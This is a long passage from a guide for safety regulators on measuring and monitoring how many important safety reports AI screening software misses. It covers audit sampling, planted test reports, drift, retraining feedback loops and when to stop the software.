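Human reviewers also reject relevant documents that the software has shown them. Regulators would miss these errors with an elusion sample, which is drawn only from the documents the software discarded. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example in which a sample of the discarded pile alone puts recall at 76%. Samples from all three piles (discarded by software, rejected by people, and accepted) put it at 37%. In five real comparisons from 2024, the discard-only method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points.

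A case from June 2026 shows the same gap. The law firm Redgrave tested two systems on 45,004 documents about opioids. In one, contract lawyers read what the software selected, and the discard sample indicated 100% recall. But an expert who judged a random 1,000 documents from the whole collection put recall at 64%. The other system, a generative AI tool whose selections no human reviewed, scored 88%.

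Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that most of the difference came from the human filter. The older software had 97% recall before the filter was applied, but it selected three quarters of the collection. The generative tool's recall fell to 60% when the filter was added. Some of the loss is disagreement rather than error, since the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert judged relevant and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted.

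In the running example, reviewers reject about 4,750 of the 5,043 flagged reports, including four or five important ones. That is about one in 1,050, compared with one in 19,000 in the set-aside pile, so an hour spent rereading rejected reports is about 18 times as likely to find a missed important report as an hour spent on the set-aside pile. A second person could reread all the rejected reports in 238 hours a year. No other check in this section would recover as many important reports per hour.

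American courts differ on how much checking a party must do or disclose. Judges in the Uber and insulin pricing cases required samples from all three piles. In 2026 another court declined to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates for a generative AI review, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) argues that sampling and validation made even that review defensible.

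The legal standard in a lawsuit is a reasonable search, and Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, asks whether finding the 20% of documents missed at 80% recall is worth the expense. It may not be for a lawsuit, but that argument is weaker for a safety regulator, because a single report can contain the whole warning, as one did six weeks before the crash of TWA Flight 514.

### Planting known important reports

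A regulator can measure recall directly by planting reports of known importance among the incoming ones and counting how many the software flags. Staff take an old report that led to action, change the date, place and registration, and submit it by the normal route, so that the test covers file conversion and coding as well as scoring. One person keeps a list of the planted reports and removes them before they reach the permanent database or anyone acts on them.

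Testing the software with planted reports takes far fewer reports than sampling does. If it flags all 59 planted reports, reviewers can be 95% confident, by the rule used in the earlier calculation, that its recall on such reports is at least 95%. Smaller tests are less precise. If the software flags 27 of 30, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

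Planted reports test the screener only on reports like them. Staff can plant only hazards that somebody has already recognised, and those are likely to be easier to catch. In 2010 NHTSA would probably have planted complaints about air bags that failed to inflate, which its screener already forwarded. The results would have looked good even though the screener was missing complaints about knees and keys. Reports from the software's training data are also too easy, so staff should not use them.

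Staff or a language model can make the test harder by rewording a known important report, misspelling words in it, shortening it or adding the kinds of errors that scanning introduces. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that if software catches one random variant of each of 300 relevant items, we can be 97.5% confident that it misses at most 1.2% of such variants on average. This result applies only to the kinds of alteration that the tester chose.

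Planted reports can test the auditors too. If the regulator puts ten reports it knows are important into an audit sample and the auditors notice seven, it has a rough basis for the 70% used in the correction above.

### Comparing two independent screens

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of important reports in a stream if two screens search it.

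Suppose one screen finds 40 important reports and the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second screen found 24 of the first screen's 40, so it seems to find 60% of important reports. If its 30 finds are 60% of the total, the total is 50:

estimated total = first screen's finds × second screen's finds ÷ finds in common = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the screens found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different reports, so an estimated four remain. With numbers this small, this estimate is unstable. If the overlap had been 20 instead of 24, the estimated total would have been 60, not 50.

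The formula also assumes that a report missed by one screen is no harder than average for the other to catch. Suppose there are another 20 important reports, all written so blandly that neither screen flags them. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70. The estimate is too low whenever the two screens tend to miss the same reports.

Real data show how large this error can be. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had people and language models screen 1,131 research papers about the meaning of human gaze. After reading the full texts, the researchers identified 316 that belonged in the review. The table applies the formula to their counts.

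| Two screens | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated misses | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 261 and 262 | 247 | 277 | 1 | 40 |
| Lead researcher and a team of assistants | 262 and 260 | 212 | 321 | 11 | 6 |
| Lead researcher and GPT-5.4 | 262 and 261 | 216 | 317 | 10 | 9 |
| Team of assistants and GPT-5.4 | 260 and 261 | 225 | 302 | 6 | 20 |

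Running the same model twice gave an estimate of one missed paper when at least 40 were missing. The estimate was almost perfect when the model was paired with the lead researcher, but not when it was paired with the assistants, so adding a human screener does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The count of known misses may also be too low, because nobody read the full text of papers rejected by all four of the original screens, which included both human screens and the first GPT-5.4 run.

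Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, while the usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3.

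A majority vote is a poor way to combine such models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98%. For screening, it is safer to send a report to a human reviewer if any model flags it.

The second screen should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. Good options include a list of rules written by experienced inspectors and a reader who cannot see the software's flags. Even then, the regulator should treat the estimated number of misses as a minimum.

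### Tracing back from accidents and recalls

When an accident, product recall or investigation reveals a hazard, staff can search the archive for earlier reports of it and see how each was screened. This is the only check here that starts from hazards known to be real, including ones nobody had thought of when the reports arrived. If ten investigations uncover 40 early reports, and ten of those had been set aside, screening's recall on those reports was 75%.

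The search has to cover the narratives as well as the codes, since the first ignition switch complaint was filed under headlights. The French similarity search described earlier was built for this kind of work. Tanguy and colleagues also tried a tool for hazards that are harder to define. An expert sketches a rough category, then refines it with the software by judging examples.

Tracing back is slow. The ignition switch evidence accumulated for more than ten years before the recall. The method also misses any hazard that has not yet caused an accident or an investigation. Hindsight is also a problem because a vague complaint about stalling looks important to anyone who knows what happened next. To reduce this bias, staff can mix the early reports with ordinary ones from the same months and give them to a reader who does not know about the accident. If that reader also passes over a report,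 it may not have been recognisable as a warning at the time.

If a blind reader recognises a traced report, the office can add it to the collection for planting. Over several years, this makes the planted reports depend less on what the office already knew how to find.

### How much language models miss in literature screening

Medical researchers who write systematic reviews sort thousands of papers by title and abstract and read only the promising ones in full. Their screening is the best available comparison for safety reports, because people have often screened the whole set, so researchers can count the relevant papers that software missed.

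Language models vary widely in how many relevant papers they find. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined 54 sets of classifications by language models and found that 46 missed more than half of the relevant papers. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts in 12,360 runs. Recall averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so the choice of prompt, model and review can matter a great deal. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports that small models can find every relevant paper if the user accepts many false alarms.

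In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, three models had recall between 77% and 100% on five reviews. One of those reviews had only 20 relevant papers among 3,966. If a model found all 20, its true recall could still be 86%. Even in that review, relevant papers were ten times as common as important reports are in the running example.

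In the study by Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 matched the human screens' recall of about 83% when it received the papers in files of about 100, but it found only 67% of the relevant papers when it received all 1,131 at once. Two runs with the same settings disagreed on 94 papers, 29 of which were relevant. A regulator should therefore audit the whole setup, including the prompt and the batch size, and rescreen some reports to see whether the answer changes. Newer models may do better, but people found all seven of the papers that only one screen found.

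### Deciding when to stop reading

If software ranks reports by score, auditors could keep reading below the threshold until continuing no longer seems worthwhile. Legal and medical reviewers have many rules for when to stop, most of which assume that relevant documents are fairly common. One rule in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* is to stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found. With 45 important reports, auditors would stop after 2,453 documents, which is less than half of the flagged pile.

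Stopping after a long run of unimportant reports fails for a similar reason. Important reports in the set-aside pile are on average 19,000 reports apart, so a run of 1,000 without one is normal. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a method related to the two-screen estimate to judge how many relevant documents remain. Its cautious version stops the review only when the upper end of the estimate is low enough, which would be hard to achieve with so few important reports found.

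*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes weighing the expected benefit of further reading against the effort it takes, instead of aiming for a fixed recall. This approach suits regulators better. Finding each additional important report took 125 hours of reading in the earlier example of a lower threshold, and would take about 950 hours in the set-aside pile as a whole. A regulator might reasonably accept 125 hours per report but not 950.

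In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stop reviewing papers once those already read contain enough evidence for a decision. In most of their tests, the conclusion matched the one drawn from all the evidence. This would work for an investigator collecting complaints about a known defect, who can stop once there are enough to open a case. It does not help with hazards that nobody is looking for yet.

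### A monthly audit plan

The plan below is for the regulator in the running example, which receives about 8,300 reports a month. The software flags about 420 of them, and reviewers reject nearly 400 of those. Figalová and colleagues recorded times of 1.0 to 1.4 minutes per title and abstract, so the three minutes usually allowed for a full narrative is not generous.

| Task | Reports a month | Hours a month | What a year of it can provide |
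|---|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample of set-aside reports | 300 | 15 | If all are clean, a limit of about 80 misses |
| Read extra reports near the threshold and in small or new categories | 200 | 10 | Examples of likely misses |
| Reread flagged reports that reviewers rejected | 400 | 20 | About four of the important reports that reviewers discarded |
| Prepare, submit and remove planted reports | 20 | 6 | Recall on known hazards, to within about four percentage points |
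| Run a second, rule-based screen and read what only it flags | 80 | 4 | A minimum estimate of the total missed |
| Trace one accident, recall or investigation back | Varies | 8 | Examples of warnings that were lost, and where |
| Discuss doubtful reports and calculate the results | – | 7 | A record of each decision |
| Total | | 70 | |

The yearly limit of 80 misses assumes that the software did not change, so the count starts again after a major update. Auditors should not check reports they screened themselves, and their sheets should not show which pile a report came from. To hide this, the random, extra and rejected reports can go into one shuffled queue, with a few planted reports and a few that reviewers had accepted. Before the first month, the regulator should write down which results would count as a failure, since the remedies in the next section depend on that definition.

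Auditing the set-aside reports takes 70 hours a month, or 840 a year, which is about half of one full-time job. Experts spend 252 hours a year reading flagged reports, less than a third of the time the audit takes, so a budget that covers only the flagged reports is far too small. Together, the two tasks take about 1,090 hours a year, compared with 5,000 for reading every report.

An office that can spare only 30 hours a month should still reread rejected reports and use planted reports, which together take 26 hours, and spend the remaining four on about 80 randomly chosen set-aside reports. A sample this small provides almost no statistical assurance, but it means someone regularly sees what the software is setting aside.

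## Keeping watch after the system is in use

Tests before launch measure how well the software handles reports written at that time. Performance can fall later because the world changes, people write reports differently, somebody alters the software, or the software retrains on its own decisions. One named official, the system's owner, should watch for all four.

### The world changes

Drift is a change over time in the reports, or in their meaning, that makes software less accurate. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) describe three forms, and interference with satellite navigation can produce all of them. The content changes when pilots describe false positions that older reports never mention. The mix of reports changes when one kind of event becomes more common. For example, incidents linked to a lost GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to Agence Europe's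 *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risk of interference*. The same words can also change their meaning, since a brief loss of GPS once suggested a faulty receiver and may now suggest jamming.

Holzinger and Colletti trained models on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts up to a given date, then tested them on earlier and later periods. The models that were most accurate on data from their training period lost accuracy fastest on later data, because they relied on details that soon went out of date. The owner should therefore ask a supplier for results on each year after the training data ended.

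Some failures are easier to notice than others. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a model in use across the US veterans' health system produced more false alarms over time, which staff who handle alerts will notice. The decline of a model that predicts hospital admissions from a children's emergency department was harder to notice. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that, without retraining, the chance that the model ranked an admitted child above one who went home fell from 85% in 2019 to 80% in 2024, and the model increasingly underestimated the higher risks. Weekly retraining kept the 2024 figure at 84%, and monthly retraining did about as well overall.

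Unlike that hospital, which eventually learned whether each child needed admission, a regulator doesn't find out whether the software was right to set a report aside. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as growth in the "other" category, unfamiliar technical terms, and warnings discovered in earlier reports after an accident. People should keep reading every report about a new aircraft type or vehicle system until the office has enough expert labels to retrain and test the software.

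A system's performance does not always drift. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital tool for a year during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that its performance stayed within the limits of normal variation.

### The way people report changes

A new form or code list can make screening software less accurate even if the hazards stay the same. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) treats a hospital's switch to new diagnosis codes in October 2015 and changes in its patients as separate causes of drift. A regulator can make a similar distinction by keeping a calendar of new forms, codes and reporting duties, and comparing the software's results before and after each date.

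According to Powel, EASA recently shortened its forms and began filling in some details from the reporter's login. This saves time, but shorter narratives could make screening less accurate. Ihshaish and colleagues tested models trained on the main account of an event in NASA's ASRS database by giving them a second person's account of the same event. The models' macro-average F1 fell by 0.17 to 0.19. The second accounts were typically about half as long, and the drop almost disappeared when the two accounts were similar in length. The system's owner should therefore track the typical length of narratives and retest the software if they get shorter.

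The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to file them. ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, puts the pilot reporting ratio for satellite navigation interference at between 2.6% and 8.1%. If the ratio rose from the bottom of that range to the top, the number of reports would roughly triple without any increase in interference.

More recently, people have begun using AI to help them write. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, estimates from a small early sample that people used AI in up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. Some used it to organise their case or overcome a language barrier. Other submissions were very long or incoherent, or cited laws and decisions that do not exist. Ombudsman WA's *AI in complaints* lists formal language, rigid structure and repeated phrases among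 the signs of AI writing.

When people use AI to write safety reports, it may remove an odd detail or add a plausible false one. Its stock phrases could also make unrelated car complaints look like a cluster. A form can ask for the reporter's own words, then offer AI help, and save both versions. Staff can also include AI-rewritten versions of old important reports among those they plant to test the screening.

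### The software changes

Retraining, a new prompt or a supplier's update can all change which reports the software flags. Suppose the old version catches 45 of 50 known important reports and the new one catches 46. The new version may still miss three reports that the old one caught, if it also catches four that the old one missed. The owner should run both versions on the last three months of reports and have experts read those that only the old version flagged. At three minutes each, reading 500 reports would take 25 hours.

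*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out rules for maintaining a laboratory tool that detects antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Staff retrain the tool every six months, and immediately if recall or another measure falls below a set limit. They release a new version only if it ranks recent samples at least as well as the old one, and they record which training data each version used. These are good rules for a transport regulator to copy, although the recall limit of 55% would be far too low for screening safety reports. The regulator should also check rare hazards separately.

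Staff also have to check that the installed program matches the version they tested. The Dutch probation service advises courts using OxRec, a formula that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. The Dutch justice inspectorate found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since its introduction in 2018, and that it also used a wrong number for drug problems. In simulations that also included other faults in how the service applied the formula, about 21% of cases fell in the wrong risk class for general reoffending, and most of those were rated too low. Staff could have found the swap on the first day by calculating a few cases by hand.

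The supplier of a hosted model may change the software without the regulator's knowledge. The contract should require advance notice of changes, access to the previous version for a fixed period, and a way to export all records if the regulator stops using the service.

### The software learns from itself

Reviewers label only the reports they see, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If the office files every unread report as unimportant and retrains the software on those records, the software learns to treat its misses as correct answers.

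Suppose 10,000 reports a year describe frozen cockpit displays, and 100 of them are important. (These numbers are larger than in the running example to keep the arithmetic simple.) The software cannot tell which are important, so it flags 5,000 of the reports at random. Reviewers find 50 important reports, and the other 50 go into the file as unimportant. The training data now label 0.5% of the reports as important, when the true share is 1%.

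If the software retrains each year on the previous year's records and flags these reports in proportion to their recorded importance, it flags a quarter of them after the first retraining, and reviewers find 25 important ones. The recorded share of important reports falls to 0.25%, so after the second retraining the software flags an eighth and reviewers find 12 or 13. Recall calculated from the office's own records is 100% every year, because those records list a report as important only if the software flagged it.

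Suppose experts also read a random 10% of the set-aside reports. In the first year they read 500 and find about five important ones. Each report they read represents ten set-aside reports, so the office should give each of the 500 labels a weight of ten in the training data and leave out the unread reports. The table shows how many of the 100 important reports the software flags on average.

| | No random labels | Random labels without weights, unread reports filed as unimportant | Random labels with weights |
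|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After the first retraining | 25 | 27–28 | 50 |
| After the second retraining | 12–13 | 17 | 50 |

Random labels slow the decline and weighting stops it, but the software still misses half of these reports because the labels give it no new way to tell which are important. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that weighted results can vary widely when cases have a small chance of being selected. If there were ten important reports a year instead of 100, the software would set aside five at first, and a 10% sample would contain none of them 59% of the time. Early warnings found after accidents are therefore valuable training examples too.

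Leaving unread reports out of the training data would be enough in this example, because the software flags reports at random. Real software is more likely to flag reports that contain certain words, so the reports it flags are not typical. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on such cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that full labels would give.

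De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, say that standard statistical corrections often fail when outcomes are known only for the cases people chose to pursue. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to help fill in the missing outcomes. At a regulator, this could reinforce a consistent mistake, since NHTSA's screener consistently gave stalling engines low priority.

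When busy reviewers leave the system's wrong suggestions uncorrected, more false labels enter the training data, a problem that *SURF* (2020) models. In image experiments, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that bias grew more when the model had supplied a larger share of the labels. The office should train only on labels that a reviewer has actively confirmed.

### What to record

The system should save the following for every report, including those that nobody reads.

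| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Original narrative and any rewritten versions | Finding details that a summary left out |
| Versions of the model and prompt, and the threshold | Dating a fault and listing the reports it affected |
| Score and suggestion | Checking whether a lower threshold would have caught a miss |
| Reviewer's first answer and final decision | Measuring how far the software sways people |
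| Time spent | Spotting approvals too quick for anyone to have read the text |
| Reason for any change | Separating software errors from differences of opinion |

The system should also ask reviewers for a reason in a random share of the cases where they agree with the machine, to avoid the incentive to agree described earlier. Recording reading times can feel like surveillance, so managers should use the times to judge the process and not to rank individuals.

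The Dutch inspectorate could date the OxRec faults because the program's version history had survived. But according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the government told parliament that nobody could establish whether probation staff would have given different advice without the faults, because their judgement could not be reconstructed. A record of the staff's first answers would have helped to establish this.

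### Reading an override rate

The override rate is the share of the software's suggestions that reviewers change. Suppose reviewers change ten of 1,000 suggested codes, a rate of 1%. The software may have made only ten mistakes, and the reviewers caught them all. Or it may have made 100, in which case 90 wrong codes are now in the database.

An expert can find out which by coding a random 200 of the reports without seeing the software's suggestions. The expert can expect to disagree with the software about twice in the first case and 20 times in the second, plus the usual disagreements between coders. The owner can also plant some wrong suggestions and count how many the reviewers correct, as long as someone removes the ones they miss before those reach the permanent record.

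The rate means something different for flags. In the running example, reviewers reject about 94% of flagged reports, and nearly all of those rejections are correct. A sudden fall in the rate might mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped distinguishing good flags from bad ones. A rise might mean that there are more false alarms or that reviewers have grown tired of them. The owner should therefore calculate separate rates for flags, codes and risk classes.

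Management can also push the rate down. Dutch probation training material described OxRec as support for staff judgement, but an internal podcast said that their judgement without it was no better than tossing a coin. In Pennsylvania, Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that researchers found child-welfare call screeners' decisions moved closer to a tool's risk scores after its introduction. The county presents this as careful and effective use, but agreement alone doesn't show that, because decisions would also move closer to the scores if screeners simply deferred to them.

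### Rules for stepping in

The owner should write the rules before anything goes wrong, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. The limits below are suggestions for the running example.

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses 12 or more of 60 planted reports in a quarter | Lower the threshold, or read the affected kinds in full | Owner |
| The number of files received differs from the number processed | Read the unprocessed reports in full | Analyst on duty |
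| A new version skips its comparison test or fails it | Restore the old version | Analyst on duty |
| A new form, code list or vehicle type arrives | Read the affected reports in full until the software passes a new test | Owner |
| An investigation finds an early warning among the set-aside reports | Search back for similar reports | Owner |
| Reviewers overlook more than half of planted wrong suggestions | Hide suggestions until reviewers have entered their own answer | Head of the review team |

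If recall is still 90%, the software will miss about six of the 60 planted reports, and 12 or more in only about 1.5% of quarters. If recall has fallen to 70%, the rule will detect this in the first quarter about 97% of the time. It would detect a fall to 80% only a little more than half the time, so the owner should also look at results over a full year.

Lowering the threshold works only if the missed reports scored just below it. If they scored 0.02, a threshold low enough to catch them would flag nearly everything. In that case, people should read every report of that kind instead.

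If the software is found to be faulty, reviewers should search the reports it has set aside since it last passed a test. Three months of these reports would take about 1,200 hours to read. If a corrected version rescored them all and flagged 5%, reading the flagged reports would take about 60 hours.

The analyst on duty should be able to stop automatic screening without asking permission, but restarting it should require the owner's signature and a passed test. An unnecessary stop adds some reading time, while waiting for approval could cause staff to miss an important report.

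No transport regulator seems to have published an account of withdrawing an AI screening tool, but other public bodies have withdrawn or suspended theirs. Oregon stopped using a tool for screening child-abuse reports because of concern about racial disparities. The tool also would not have worked with the state's new screening process (PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a fraud-detection model after the data protection authority intervened. Journalists had found that the model wrongly flagged some groups and largely missed fraud by men and rich people, according to Computer Weekly.

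*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, by Liberty Investigates, reports that at least two risk-scoring models in Bristol, England, were quietly discontinued. Council staff had raised concerns about how the models performed, according to The Bristol Cable. A regulator should test a tool when its own reviewers repeatedly complain about it, and tell the people who submit safety reports if it withdraws the tool.

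### Who takes over the reading

The right to stop the software is of little use if nobody can do the work without it. The inspectorate warned the Dutch probation service about OxRec in mid-2025, but the service did not pause the tool until 12 February 2026. The government said that preparing new working arrangements had taken time. Staff used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, according to Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, so a delay of about seven months would mean roughly 25,000 uses.

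In the running example, the team would need two or three more trained people at short notice if it had to read every report instead of the flagged ones. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends training staff in fallback procedures. The owner should also keep a list of named substitutes and switch the software off for one day each quarter to see how many of the day's 400 reports the team can read and how many planted reports the team finds.

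If the team cannot read every report, it should start with those involving fires, serious injuries and new vehicle types, then read a random sample of the rest. The remaining reports should stay open and marked as unread. If there are no longer enough substitutes for every report to be read, the owner should train replacements before letting the software set aside any further kinds of report.
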